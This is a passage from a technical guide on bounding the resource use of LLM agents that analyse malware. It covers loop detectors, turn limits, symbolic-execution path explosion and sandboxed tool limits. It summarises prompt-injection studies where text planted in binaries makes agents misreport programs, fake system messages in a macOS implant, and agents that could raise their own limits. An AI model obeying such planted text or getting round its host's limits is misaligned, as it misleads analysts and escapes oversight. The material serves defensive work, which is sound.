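| Already finished | 5 | 1 | Normal |
| Ten updates, then no more | 37 | 33 | Normal |
| Constant updates | 40 | 36 | Limit of 40 turns |
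| Constant updates, but the tool checks only the version it saw first | 22 | 18 | Normal |

(The figures are medians of three runs.) When updates were constant, one arrived every three seconds and the directory took four seconds to process each, so the backlog never cleared. A higher iteration limit only prolonged the session. When Yu and colleagues allowed 200 iterations on a similar task, Qwen made 200 calls and Claude Sonnet 5 made 26. The tasks were selected and the background jobs were simulated, so these numbers show that runaway loops can happen, but not how often they do.

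The same problem can arise in incident response with no attacker involved. Suppose an analyst tells the agent to search the logs once the import has finished. If the affected machines keep sending logs, the import never finishes. The remedy suggested in the last row of the table is to set a fixed target at the start, such as "all logs up to 14:00". The host can also do the waiting itself and call the model only when there is something to report.

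### A loop detector in five steps

The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three checks for a stuck agent: a cap on steps, a search for repeated calls, and a test of whether anything has changed in the last few steps. A host for malware analysis can combine them as follows.

1. Normalise the call. The host rewrites the arguments in a standard form, so that capital letters or a different notation for the same address don't make two identical requests look different. It then stores a hash of the tool's name and arguments.
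2. Compare the result with earlier ones, ignoring timestamps and durations. Chen and colleagues count a step as a loop only if both the call and the result have occurred before. The same call with a new result is fine.
3. Check for new evidence. The host keeps a list of what the session has established, such as functions read, strings, addresses and types of error. A result that adds nothing to the list is a stalled step, even if its wording is new.
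4. Count the stalled steps, and return to zero when new evidence arrives. This also catches an agent that alternates between two useless calls.
5. Stop or escalate. At a low count, the host tells the model what it has been repeating and asks for a different approach or a summary. If that fails, it refuses the call, and after that it ends the session or passes the case to an analyst.

Coding agents already use the first two steps with low thresholds. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, classifies a run as stuck after four identical calls in a row return the same result, according to Chen and colleagues. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) compares hashes over the last 20 calls and catches a loop within three repetitions. Its developers added this check after the agent repeatedly tried to read a file that didn't exist. The existing iteration cap took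 effect much later.

The third step matters most against hostile tools. In the attack by Zhou and colleagues, the stage number changes with every call and every reply, so neither the call nor the result repeats exactly. But a reply such as "stage 4 accepted" contains no fact about the file under analysis, so the host should count that call as stalled.

*RADAgent* (2026) provides some evidence on how well escalation works. In this system, an open model processes DNA sequencing data, and the system prompts the model to summarise when it detects repeated calls. This happened 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop 12 times. The other two loops continued until they reached the cap on calls.

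Refusing repeated calls may not stop a model from proposing them. Chen and colleagues tested a filter that blocked duplicate calls and returned the earlier result. Qwen3-8B proposed a duplicate call in 71.3% of tasks with the filter and 69.8% without it. The filter saves the tool's running time, but the host still pays for the model call that produced each refused request, so refusing calls alone can leave it paying for a loop in which no tool runs.

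### One failing decompilation, requested five times

Suppose a function is so convoluted that Ghidra can't decompile it within the time allowed, and the agent keeps trying. In this example session, the host warns the model after three stalled steps and refuses to decompile the function again after four.

| Call | Request | Result | What the host concludes | Stalled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decompile 0x401A30, limit 30 s | Timed out after 30 s | New: this function fails | 0 |
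| 2 | Decompile 4201008, limit 30 s | Timed out after 30 s | Same address in decimal, same result | 1 |
| 3 | Decompile 0x401A30, limit 60 s | Timed out after 60 s | Longer limit, same kind of error | 2 |
| 4 | Decompile FUN_00401a30, limit 30 s | Timed out after 30 s | Ghidra's name for the same function, same result | 3, warning |
| 5 | Decompile 0x401A30, limit 120 s | Timed out after 120 s | Longer limit, same kind of error | 4, refusal from now on |
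| 6 | Disassemble 0x401A30 | 600 instructions | New evidence | 0 |

A detector that compares the raw text of the six requests would find no repetition, since they all differ. Normalisation shows that calls 2 and 4 are repeats. Calls 3 and 5 are different requests, and a person might also try a longer limit once, so the detector can identify them only by the missing evidence. The threshold of three allows one or two such attempts.

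The five failures used 270 seconds of decompiler time. If the agent had kept doubling the limit for another five attempts, it would have used two more hours.

### False alarms on legitimate work

The same detector would interrupt a sound analysis that involves a long wait. For example, an agent sends a file to a sandbox, a closed environment that runs the program and records what it does. The run takes 12 minutes, and the agent checks the status every 30 seconds, getting "running" each time. After the fourth check, the detector has counted three stalled steps and issues a warning. After the fifth, two and a half minutes into the run, it blocks further checks even though the sandbox is working normally.

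It is better to take waiting out of the agent's loop, because a higher threshold would only move the problem to slower jobs. The host starts the job, waits until it finishes or times out, and then gives the model the result, which replaces 24 model calls with one. If the agent has to see the status in the meantime, the host can accept a progress figure as new evidence, but only if it approaches a fixed total, such as "80 of 200 functions". A count of remaining items isn't enough, because in the test by Yu and colleagues that count kept changing while the work never got closer to completion.

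Two other kinds of legitimate work can trigger the detector. An agent may read forty library functions in a row and find nothing suspicious. That is progress because it rules them out, so the host should count every newly read function as evidence. An agent may also request a result again because the host has removed it from the context. The host can then return its stored copy and not count the step. The textbook's formula ignores results and reports a loop as soon as the same call appears twice within a certain number of steps, so it would flag both the second status check and the repeated reading.

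More tolerant rules are also easier for an attacker to exploit. A binary can contain thousands of new but meaningless functions, and a malicious server can return a new address in every reply. No test for new evidence can rule this out, so a detector also needs a fixed limit.

### Default turn limits in two frameworks

Agent frameworks already come with such a limit, but they count different things.

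| | OpenAI Agents SDK | LangGraph, JavaScript edition |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 turns | 25 super-steps |
| Unit | One model call and all the tool calls it requests | One round in which the framework runs one or more steps of a workflow |
| At the limit | An error, or a final answer the developer has prepared | An error |

OpenAI's release notes for the JavaScript edition give a default limit of 10. Tessl's *core agents*, third-party documentation of an older Python version, gives the same number, and OpenAI has since said that it kept the existing default. Developers can turn the limit off in both editions. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the option of a prepared final answer.

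LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, documents the default limit of 25 super-steps for the JavaScript edition. Teams that use the Python edition should check the default in their installed version. In a simple agent, the model call and the tool call are separate super-steps, so a limit of 25 allows about 12 rounds of tool use. A ten-turn limit in OpenAI's framework allows nine rounds of tool use before the final answer, but the model can request several tools in each round.

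Either default would cut off the 40-call session used earlier to estimate costs, so an analysis team will have to raise it. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* notes that complex workflows can reach the limit without being stuck, and shows how to set it to 1,000. The developer nirgi reports on LangChain's forum, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, that the error raised at the limit discards the agent's partial results.

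Neither agent's turn limit caps the total number of model calls when one agent uses another as a tool. If both have a limit of ten turns, the outer agent can start the inner one in each of its first nine turns. Even with only one inner run per turn, that makes 100 model calls, 10 by the outer agent and 90 by the inner one.

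## How a malicious binary makes analysis expensive

A turn limit counts model calls, but a single tool call can run for days. Symbolic execution is the clearest example, because each additional conditional branch can double the work. A malware author can add such branches, or loops that have the same effect, with little effect on how the malware runs. Decompilers are usually more predictable, but some files make them run out of memory or crash.

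### Symbolic execution of a four-line program

Suppose a program receives two bytes from the network, *x* and *y*, each a number from 0 to 255:

```
s = x + y
if s > 100: exit
if x == 3 * y: erase files
otherwise: wait for the next command
```

A symbolic execution engine treats both bytes as unknowns, *x* and *y*. It keeps a state for each path it follows. The state records the position in the code, the contents of memory in terms of *x* and *y*, and the path condition, which lists what must be true of the input for the program to take that path.

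1. The engine starts with one state and an empty path condition. After the first line, memory contains *s* = *x* + *y*.
2. At the first test, the engine sends the solver two queries: can *x* + *y* be greater than 100, and can it be 100 or less? Both are possible, so the engine splits the state in two. The path with *x* + *y* > 100 ends there because the program exits.
3. The other state reaches the second test with the path condition *x* + *y* ≤ 100. The engine adds *x* = 3*y* and queries the solver again, which returns a solution such as *x* = 3 and *y* = 1. These two bytes make the program erase files. The opposite case is also possible, for instance with *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, so the engine creates another state for it.

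The program has three paths. If the third line also required *y* to be greater than 50, the solver would find a contradiction, since the other two conditions together limit *y* to 25. The engine would then drop that path.

The number of paths grows quickly when the tests are independent of each other. Bailey and Nicholas (2025), in *Symbolic Execution in Practice*, a survey of the technique, give the example of a function that checks whether the first input byte is an A, the second a B, the third a C and so on. The result of one test doesn't restrict the others, so each test doubles the number of paths, and *n* tests produce up to 2ⁿ. At an illustrative rate of 1,000 paths a second, full exploration takes:

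| Independent branches | Paths | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 35 years |

More hardware hardly helps, since a thousand machines could handle only ten more branches than one in the same time. The program itself barely slows down, because a normal run follows one path and makes just 30 or 40 comparisons.

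Tests of the same value create far fewer paths. If a program compares one byte with thirty different constants, there are only 31 paths, because the byte can match at most one of them. The engine also doesn't always need to explore every path. If it is looking for an input that makes the program erase the files, it can stop once it finds one.

### Other sources of cost

A loop can create as many paths as a long series of branches. If the program repeats a step *n* times and *n* comes from the input, every possible value of *n* is a separate path. A one-byte *n* allows 256 paths, and a four-byte *n* allows more than four billion. Bailey and Nicholas note that engines usually cap the number of iterations they follow, so they can miss anything that happens only after the cap. A malware author who guesses the cap can put the important behaviour beyond it.

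A program with very few paths can still stall the solver. If the program computes a cryptographic hash of the input and compares it with a stored value, there are only two outcomes, but the solver would have to reverse the hash to reach the one where the values match. Multiplying two unknowns and calculating with decimal fractions are also difficult for the solver. According to *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026), solver time is the main computational burden in automatic deobfuscation.

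Memory addresses that depend on the input are another problem. Suppose the program uses *x* to look up a value in a table of 256 entries, as many encryption routines do. The engine can't determine which entry the program will read. It can create a state for each entry, which multiplies the paths by 256, or write one long formula that covers all the entries, which makes every later query harder to solve. It can also continue with just one entry, but this leaves the other 255 unexplored.

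Finally, every unfinished path takes up memory, because the engine has to store its state (the registers, memory and open files on that path). The total depends on the order of exploration. In a program with 30 independent branches, an engine that finishes each path before starting the next has only about 30 states waiting, though it would probably run out of time. If an engine advances all paths together, the number of states doubles at every branch. At an illustrative 1 MB per state, 17 branches would fill 128 GB, and the engine would run out of memory within minutes.

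### Protections aimed at path exploration

*How to Kill Symbolic Deobfuscation for Free* (Ollivier, Bardin and colleagues, 2019) studies how to cause path explosion deliberately. Its methods are meant to help software companies hide licence checks or secret keys from reverse engineers, but malware authors can use them against analysts.

Their work responded to the weakness of existing protections. Virtualization, one of the strongest, translates a program into instructions for an invented processor and adds an interpreter to run them. Interpreters can be nested, one running inside another, but even three layers stopped the engine on only a few of their test programs.

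Ollivier and colleagues compared two ways of adding execution paths without changing what the program does. The older method adds branches that depend on the input and puts equivalent code on both sides, so *k* branches multiply the number of paths by up to 2ᵏ. Their new method replaces a simple copy of an input byte with a loop that counts up to the byte's value. The loop produces the same value as the copy, but each possible value now has its own path. With different input bytes, *k* loops multiply the number of paths by up to 256ᵏ, while each loop adds at most 256 iterations to the program's run.

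The loops are also harder to deal with than the added branches because each path through them fits only one value of the byte. Treating the input as an unknown then gives the engine no advantage over trying every value in turn. A path through the added branches still covers a range of values, so the solver can often find a secret without exploring many paths.

The main experiment tested the protection against KLEE, a widely used engine that works on source code. The test set had 46 small synthetic programs and seven larger ones, mostly hash functions and encryption routines. KLEE explored every path of each unprotected program in less than 34 seconds. The table shows how many protected programs made KLEE reach the time limit, and how much the protection slowed the programs themselves.

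| Protection | All paths, 46 small programs, 3 h | All paths, 7 larger programs, 24 h | One secret, 15 small programs, 1 h | One secret, 7 larger programs, 8 h | Slowdown of the program (small / larger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtualization, one layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 / 1.7 times |
| Virtualization, three layers | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1,600 / 362 times |
| 13 added branches | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 / 1.0 times |
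| 3 added loops | 30 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 1.1 / 1.0 times |
| 5 added loops | 46 | 7 | 15 | 7 | 1.3 / 1.1 times |

Five loops defeated KLEE on every program and slowed the programs by 30% or less. They can create 2⁴⁰ additional paths, which would take 35 years in the earlier example. Three layers of virtualization gave much weaker protection and made the small programs 1,600 times slower, a slowdown that malware authors can rarely accept.

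Ollivier and colleagues then protected ten programs with five loops and one layer of virtualization, and tried to find the secret with KLEE and two engines that work on compiled code, BINSEC and Triton. All three solved every unprotected program within ten seconds and none of the protected ones within 24 hours. Compared with the same engine on the same program without protection, the amplification factor for time is therefore more than 8,640. It could be far higher, because the experiment stopped at 24 hours.

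None of the test programs was malware, and the engines date from 2019 or earlier. The conditions otherwise favoured the analyst, because the programs were small and KLEE had their source code, which a malware analyst doesn't have. The engines that worked on compiled code did worse than KLEE.

### Attempts to remove these protections

An analyst could remove the loops before starting the engine. Ollivier and colleagues tried this with two optimising compilers and several analysis tools. The compiler Clang replaced the simplest loop with an equivalent assignment, but none of the tools removed a slightly disguised version. A variant that relied on fake extra inputs was weaker, because both compilers detected that those inputs did not affect the result. KLEE can also merge similar paths, but this was not enough to handle the loops.

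The survey by Bailey and Nicholas, published six years later, describes methods for countering particular kinds of obfuscation, such as virtualization and conditions that always give the same result. Each method tends to work only on the scheme it was made for, and Bailey and Nicholas still consider a general solution an open problem.

Language models might help here. In *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?*, Feng and Saha (2025) trained three models to turn obfuscated C code back into clean code. GPT-4.1-mini did best, and all three improved when also given KLEE's results, such as path conditions and example inputs. However, KLEE produced those results from the original programs, which a malware analyst doesn't have. Feng and Saha also excluded programs that caused path explosion in KLEE, and none of their four kinds of obfuscation was designed to cause it. A model may well recognise that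 a loop only copies a byte, but this experiment didn't test that.

Narrowing the engine's search can be more effective. If captured network traffic reveals four of the five bytes that control the loops, the analyst can fix those four at their known values, and only 256 paths remain.

### Large functions, flattened code and damaged files

A decompiler doesn't have to explore every path, so its work normally grows much more slowly than that of a symbolic execution engine. It analyses one function at a time, so one huge function is more of a problem than many small ones. Lightrun's *Decompiler exception*, a copy of a bug report, describes a program that used several hundred comparisons, some of them nested, to choose which message to print. Ghidra stopped with an error because the decompiled result exceeded its 50 MB limit. At four bytes per token, 50 MB is about 12 million tokens, far more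 than a model could read anyway.

Harmless large files can also exhaust memory. The GitHub user justanotheranonymoususer (2020) reported in *Ghidra export out of memory for a large file* that Ghidra ran out of memory while exporting `electron.exe`, a harmless program of about 120 MB. Some of Ghidra's optional steps are also slow, such as the one that uses the decompiler to work out the parameters of every function. Fox-IT's *EarlyRemoval, in the Conservatory, with the Wrench* quotes Ghidra's warning that this step can take a significant amount of time, which is why it is off by default for large programs. An agent that can change the settings could turn it back on.

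Control-flow flattening hides the order in which a program's code runs. It cuts a function into blocks and puts them inside one loop, where a variable determines which block runs next. A decompiler has to work out which values can reach each block, and any block appears able to follow any other. This probably makes decompilation slower, and it certainly makes the result harder to read, so an agent may need more calls to understand it. The effect on symbolic execution is small. In experiments by Ollivier and colleagues, flattening and disguised arithmetic slowed KLEE by at most a factor of ten on the small programs.

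Packing stores the real program in compressed or encrypted form and restores it at run time. Decompiling a packed file is often quick but useless, since the output shows only the short unpacking routine. The malware author can nest any number of layers, and the agent has to repeat the work for each one. With five layers, it has to extract the hidden program five times, usually by running it, and import and analyse each new layer before it knows whether another one follows.

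A malformed file can exploit a bug in the analysis tool. *CVE-2026-52753*, an entry by the security company Mondoo, documents such a bug in Ghidra before version 12.0.3. Programs written in Rust contain encoded function names, which Ghidra decodes. The affected versions set no limit on the length of the decoded name, so a crafted name could make memory use grow exponentially until Ghidra crashed. The severity rating of 6.7 out of 10 assumes that the attack needs a user's active participation, but that requirement offers little protection when an agent opens every file it receives.

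IDA Pro, the other major decompiler, has had a similar problem. MITRE's *CVE-2024-44083* (2024) covers a bug in versions up to 8.4 that makes IDA Pro crash on a file with a long chain of jumps leading to the program's real starting point. The entry describes this as an inconvenience in many uses and not a security issue. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-44083* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the bug's severity as high, at 7.5. The milder judgement makes sense for a human analyst, who notices the crash and tries something else. On a server that analyses files automatically, a crash can interrupt other sessions, and an agent that restarts the tool with the same file will crash it again.

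### What an agent adds

All of these resource demands existed before anyone used language models for malware analysis. But a human analyst usually looks at a function before starting a symbolic execution engine, and stops the engine when it is clearly making no progress. With an agent, the model makes these decisions based on the text in its context.

An agent may choose the wrong tool or point it at the wrong code. Radey and colleagues note that unfamiliar obfuscation makes agents more likely to misjudge which parts of a program matter. An agent might therefore ask an analysis engine to explore a function whose only purpose is to waste time.

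When the engine times out, the agent may try again with a higher limit, as in the earlier decompilation example. This is almost useless against path explosion. In the program with 30 branches, an engine that explores 1,000 paths a second covers 0.06% of the paths in ten minutes. If the agent doubles the limit five times and each run starts from the beginning, the six runs take ten and a half hours in total, and the last one covers 1.8%. If the error message is only "timed out", the model can't tell this case from one in which the engine had almost finished. Including the number of unfinished paths, and whether that number was still rising, would help.

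Reverse-engineering agents often stop only when they submit an answer or use up their budget of turns or tokens. *Reveree* (2026), a study of how such agents fail, describes this as the usual loop in security competitions. If a file prevents the agent from finding an answer, the session runs until the budget is gone.

### Text in the file that steers the agent

Compilers normally discard comments but keep text that the program uses when it runs, and the decompiler shows that text to the model. In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026) used such text to make an agent describe the wrong program. They made the text look like part of the agent's own earlier work, with a claim that the first decompilation was faulty and the code of a different program as the correct result. They used an automated search to try many wordings of the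 claim until one worked on Qwen3-8B.

The attack succeeded on all four programs in the experiment. The agent once reported that a program that prints "Hello, World!" calculates Fibonacci numbers. The same files also fooled GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that was not used in the search. But the programs were tiny, and neither model was among the strongest available in 2026. Ghidra also cuts off text after 2,048 characters, which limits how much fake code fits into a function. A human analyst would easily notice the planted text.

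Santos-Grueiro tested stronger models and got less uniform results. The 35 unsafe proposals in 40 cases mentioned earlier came from GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which received the extracted material directly. In another part of the study, the same two models used tools in a two-turn loop. The planted text reached them in all 32 sessions, but neither proposed the unsafe action. A larger preliminary study with four models also found no clear increase in planted conclusions when no defense was in place. Evidently, whether such text works depends a great deal on how the host presents it and what the agent is doing.

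More tools don't necessarily give better protection. Santos-Grueiro planted a false claim in 16 programs and gave two models the combined output of Ghidra and two other analysis tools. A simple check that counted supporting records accepted the claim in all 32 cases, because each tool had extracted the same planted evidence. An agent that confirms its findings this way runs three analyses but gets only one piece of evidence. A stricter check that grouped records by origin rejected all 32 false claims and still accepted all 32 true ones.

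Both studies measured whether agents reached wrong conclusions or made unsafe proposals. Neither compared the tokens, processor time or memory that agents used on hostile and clean files, so they don't show that a binary can exhaust an agent's resources. The attack by Crawford and colleagues could even shorten a session by giving the agent a convincing answer early.

The evidence on exhaustion comes from other kinds of agents. *From Shield to Target* (2026), a study of attacks on the safety checks around agents, describes an earlier attack, OverThink, which hides difficult reasoning problems in documents so that the model spends effort solving them. A malware author could put such a problem in a program's text. The attack by Zhou and colleagues transfers less easily because the attacker must control a tool. *From Shield to Target* describes this as a much stronger position than being able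 to insert text into what the agent reads.

*Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which proposes a defence against resource exhaustion, assumes an attacker much like a malware author. This attacker can make tool results and error messages long, repetitive or misleading, but can't change the host's budget or its record of what the session has used.

### Malware that pretends the agent has run out of resources

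That distinction matters for the macOS implant from the first section, which is designed to cut an agent's analysis short. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes 38 fake system messages in the file, including reports of an expired session token, a process stopped for lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failed operations. The messages imitate the markers a host might use to separate its instructions from the file's contents. SentinelLABS attributes the implant with high confidence to attackers aligned with North Korea. It didn't measure whether the messages work on any agent.

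Nothing has run out in this attack, but a fake memory error could still trigger a wasteful second run if the agent believes it and normally handles such errors by repeating the analysis with more memory. The host can easily check whether an error is real because the operating system reports how much memory and disk space each tool has used. The host should pass that information to the model separately from the file's contents, and never start a retry because of an error message that appears only in the file.

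## Running decompilers and symbolic execution under limits

The host can't predict which file will make a decompiler run for hours or make symbolic execution fill the machine's memory with unfinished paths, but it can run lightweight tools first and give each heavier tool one specific task and a fixed resource limit.

### From triage to one question

This order is older than language-model agents. *FIRMUSB* (Hernandez, Fowze and colleagues, 2017) used it to check the built-in software of USB devices, because a malicious flash drive can register as a keyboard and type commands. FIRMUSB first searches the software for known USB data structures, then uses static analysis (examining the code without running it) to find the instructions that refer to them. It starts symbolic execution only after that, to answer one question, such as whether the device can identify itself as an input device like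 a keyboard. On one malicious flash drive, this targeting was seven times faster than unrestricted symbolic execution. The processor was a simple design from 1980, so the speedup could be very different for a Windows program.

An analysis agent can work in a similar order:

1. **Triage.** The host runs the quick checks from the first section's example, without a model, and looks for stored results under the file's hash. Decompilation is worth its cost if the file is unknown and contains code that could matter. If the file is packed, the agent should unpack it first.
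2. **Decompilation of selected functions.** The agent starts with functions that triage links to something suspicious, such as those that open network connections or delete files. It moves on to their callers and callees only if the code it has read gives a reason.
3. **Symbolic execution of one question.** The agent names a start, a target and the inputs to treat as unknown.

Symbolic execution needs the most justification. The decompiled code should show that the target matters to the investigation, that an input determines whether the program reaches it, and that no obvious obstacle lies on the way, such as a cryptographic hash of the unknown input. For the earlier program that erases files, the agent would search for the two bytes that trigger the deletion, starting right after the program receives them and targeting the call that erases files. The angr framework accepts a start, a target,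 and addresses to avoid, so it can drop every path that reaches the exit. The host can reject any request that lacks a start or a target.

When symbolic execution starts in the middle of a program, the engine lacks the memory state that the skipped code would have produced, so it may find a path that no real run could take. The agent should therefore test any solution by running the program with it in a sandbox.

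An agent can often use a short script instead of symbolic execution. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested three models on 20 small puzzle programs, each of which accepts only a certain password, file or key. One program has a checksum designed to be awkward for symbolic execution but manageable with a targeted script. GPT-5.5 solved it in 69 seconds with seven commands, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 ran out of time. In general, GPT-5.5 turned its findings into a small script sooner, while the other two spent longer exploring.

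### Which limit catches which failure

No single limit is enough, because a tool can exhaust one resource while barely using another. The names with dots in the table are settings for control groups, a Linux feature that limits a set of processes together, including any processes they start.

| Limit | Failure it catches | What can still go wrong | Where to set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A tool hangs or waits for input that never comes | The tool fills the memory within seconds | The host, outside the tool |
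| Processor time | A tool keeps many cores busy | A sleeping tool never reaches the limit | The host reads the total in `cpu.stat` and stops the group |
| Memory | States accumulate, or a damaged file triggers a bug | A hard solver query runs for days in little memory | `memory.max` and `memory.swap.max` |
| Process count | A script or sample keeps starting new processes | One process does all the damage | `pids.max` |
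| Disk space | An archive unpacks to an enormous size | The tool computes forever without writing anything | A fixed-size file system for the working directory |
| Live states | Paths multiply | A few states grow very large | The script that runs the engine |
| Loop iterations | The input determines the length of a loop | The engine misses behaviour after the cap | angr's `LoopSeer` |
| Solver time per query | One formula is too hard | Thousands of easy queries add up | angr's solver settings |

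The control-group setting `cpu.max` limits how much processor time a group gets in each short period, so it slows a tool down but never stops it. If a group exceeds `memory.max`, Linux may kill only one of its processes, and the others may restart it. Setting `memory.oom.group` makes Linux kill the whole group instead. Control groups can limit how fast a tool reads and writes to disk, but not how much disk space it uses.

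The limit on live states should take effect before the memory limit, because an engine that stops at its own cap can still report what it found, but if Linux kills it for using too much memory, unsaved results are lost. At an illustrative 10 MB per state, an engine that advances all paths together reaches 4,096 live states, or about 41 GB, after 12 independent branches. Eight workers on a 128 GB machine can have at most 16 GB each, or 1,600 states, so a cap of 1,000 leaves some room for the engine itself. The memory limit is still needed because the size of a state varies a lot, since states can share unchanged memory and their path conditions get longer as they advance.

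### Settings in Ghidra and other decompilers

Ghidra's *Decompiler Options* lists four limits that apply to each function separately. Ghidra's *Class DecompileOptions*, the reference page for programmers, lists the calls that set these limits and explains what happens when a function exceeds each one.

| Limit per function | Call that sets it | If the function exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds of analysis | `setDefaultTimeout` | Ghidra aborts the decompilation |
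| Megabytes of output | `setMaxPayloadMBytes` | Ghidra aborts the decompilation |
| Machine instructions | `setMaxInstructions` | Ghidra doesn't decompile the function |
| Entries in a jump table | `setMaxJumpTableEntries` | Ghidra doesn't recover the table or follow its branches |

The jump-table limit is the riskiest of these because Ghidra still returns code when a function exceeds it. Programs use jump tables to choose among many cases, and malware may use one to choose among the commands its operator can send. The decompiled code could look complete but lack the branches the analyst needs.

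Ghidra has a command-line version for automated use. Its `-analysisTimeoutPerFile` option limits the initial analysis of each file. When the time runs out, Ghidra interrupts the analysis, saves the results of the passes that have finished, and runs any scripts scheduled to follow. Those scripts need their own limit, because one that decompiles 500 functions with a 30-second timeout for each could run for more than four hours without exceeding any timeout. The `-max-cpu` option caps the number of processor cores Ghidra uses, and the depth given with `-recursive` sets how many levels of nested archives it opens.

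Other decompilers limit the size of the functions they process. By default, the decompiler from Hex-Rays, the company behind IDA Pro, does not process functions over 64 KB, mainly to keep batch jobs fast. Users can raise the limit, and an agent sometimes should, because a malware author can easily pad an important function past 64 KB. *Analysis budget*, from the documentation of flatline, a small open-source decompiler library, suggests a low instruction limit for a first pass over many functions. This makes each call faster, but the output may be incomplete.

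### When a timeout inside the tool fails

A tool's own timeout works only if the tool checks it, and some ways of calling Ghidra never do. Ghidra doesn't currently enforce the decompiler timeout in its interactive window, and in the old version 9.0.2, the simplest scripting call imposed no timeout.

When a symbolic execution engine runs past its time limit, the cause is usually the solver. For example, angr is written in Python and passes its formulas to Z3, a solver written in a compiled language. If a Python script sets a ten-minute alarm that goes off during a solver query, Python can't respond until the query returns, which could be hours later. A time limit inside the solver helps, but the solver checks it only at certain points and may overrun it.

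Some tools also start other processes, which can outlive them. Ghidra runs its decompiler as a separate process that the calling program has to shut down. If the host kills only the main program, the decompiler may keep computing a result that will never be used. With repeated timeouts, abandoned decompilers could gradually build up on the machine while the host's records show no active jobs.

The operating system should therefore enforce a second limit from outside. The host starts each tool in its own control group and, for a two-minute allowance, could proceed like this:

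1. After 110 seconds, it asks the tool to stop and save its results.
2. After 120 seconds, it writes to `cgroup.kill`, which makes Linux kill every process in the group, including those the tool started.
3. It confirms that the group is empty, records the processor time and peak memory, and deletes the working directory.

Ghidra's option for deleting a project takes effect only after the analysis finishes, so a killed run probably leaves its files behind, and the host has to delete them. The tool should also save each decompiled function as soon as it is ready, because a process that has stopped responding can't save on request.

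### Keeping the agent away from the limits

The agent must not be able to change or bypass the limits. Radey and colleagues examined the code of existing agents and found that many let the model run any command. One of them, a penetration-testing agent called HackSynth, accepts any shell command, though only inside a container, an isolated environment with its own file system. An agent that can run any command could raise a decompiler's size limit in the configuration file, perhaps after reading a suggestion to do so in the malware, or start a second copy of the tool.

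The CrackMeBench setup is a useful example. David and Gervais ran every command in a container without network access. The agent could read the program and the helper commands but not change them, and it could write only to one working directory. Calls to the model took place outside the container, so the provider's passwords never entered it. The host also shortened long command output and removed terminal colour codes, because these had been using up context.

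A security team could keep the tools' configuration files in the read-only part and the control-group settings outside the container. Radey and colleagues note that reverse-engineering tools often require administrator rights, and a process with such rights could change its own limits if it could reach these settings. If each session runs in its own container, a file that crashes the decompiler, like those that exploit the IDA Pro bug described earlier, interrupts only its own analysis.

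### A queue of 200 files

With a limit on every step, a team can calculate how long a queue will take at worst. Suppose 200 suspicious attachments arrive at once. The host allows 10 seconds of triage and two minutes of decompilation for each, and ten minutes of symbolic execution for at most 20 of them. (These figures are illustrative.)

In the worst case, triage takes 2,000 worker-seconds, decompilation 24,000 and symbolic execution 12,000, for a total of 38,000. Eight evenly loaded workers would finish in 4,750 seconds, or about 1.3 hours. One worker may start a long job just as the others finish, but this adds at most 11 minutes as long as no worker sits idle while a job is waiting. These figures exclude time spent waiting for the model.

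Decompilation takes up almost two thirds of the worst-case total, although the limit for symbolic execution is five times as long. Halving the decompilation limit would save 12,000 worker-seconds, as much as dropping symbolic execution. The cap of 20 files on symbolic execution saves even more. If all 200 files could have ten minutes each, the worst case would be 146,000 worker-seconds, or about five hours on eight workers. An attacker could still fill all 20 places with files that look interesting, so the host should rank requests by importance instead of accepting the first 20.

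Retries have to come out of the same allowance. If every step could run twice, the worst case would double to 2.6 hours.

A second decompiler would also add up to 24,000 worker-seconds, but running it may be worthwhile for some files. In *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, five small or inexpensive models classified 100 programs from the output of Ghidra, RetDec or both. Four of the models scored 4 to 14 points higher out of 100 with both outputs than with either one alone, while the fifth did slightly worse. The score combines the share of malware a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Most of the gain came from malware that the models had missed when they had only one output. A team could therefore reserve the second decompiler for files where the first one stopped early or produced code that the agent can't interpret.

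### What a stopped tool should return

As the previous section explained, the words "timed out" alone tell the agent too little. A more useful result for an illustrative symbolic execution run would look like this:

```
stopped by:        live states (1,000 of 1,000) after 214 s
question:          which 5 bytes lead from 0x401F00 to 0x4021B0?
coverage:          31 of 48 code blocks reached; target not reached
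unfinished paths:  1,000, still rising
partial results:   byte 1 is 7 on every unfinished path
retry:             more time: no
                   some bytes fixed: yes
```

The coverage line is there because an agent can easily mistake "not reached" for "unreachable", which would make a hostile file look harmless. The equivalent for a decompiler is the number of functions it completed, plus any it rejected or cut short. In the command-line version of Ghidra, a script can call `getHeadlessAnalysisTimeoutStatus()` to check whether the initial analysis timed out. If the analysis timed out and the script doesn't check, the agent receives a half-analysed program that looks finished.

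Fixed rules in the host can fill in the retry line. More time may help if the number of unfinished paths was falling when the run stopped. If the number was rising, the agent needs a narrower question, such as one that starts later or sets some input bytes to known values. After a solver timeout, the agent could replace the difficult calculation with a value observed in a sandbox. If a function was too large for the decompiler, disassembly may still work. After a crash, the host should not allow a retry with the same file and tool version.

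### Caching results by hash and settings

Companies often receive the same malicious attachment many times, and the host can avoid repeating the work by storing results under each file's hash. If 60 of the 200 files in the queue were exact copies of others, the worst case for decompilation would fall by 7,200 worker-seconds. Ghidra has its own cache, but it keeps only recently viewed functions so that users can move back and forth between them.

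The cache key should include the file's hash, the tool, its version, its settings and the address of the function. Ghidra and RetDec produce different code from the same file, and even within Ghidra, an option that removes apparently unreachable code changes the result. For symbolic execution, the key also needs the start, the target and any fixed inputs.

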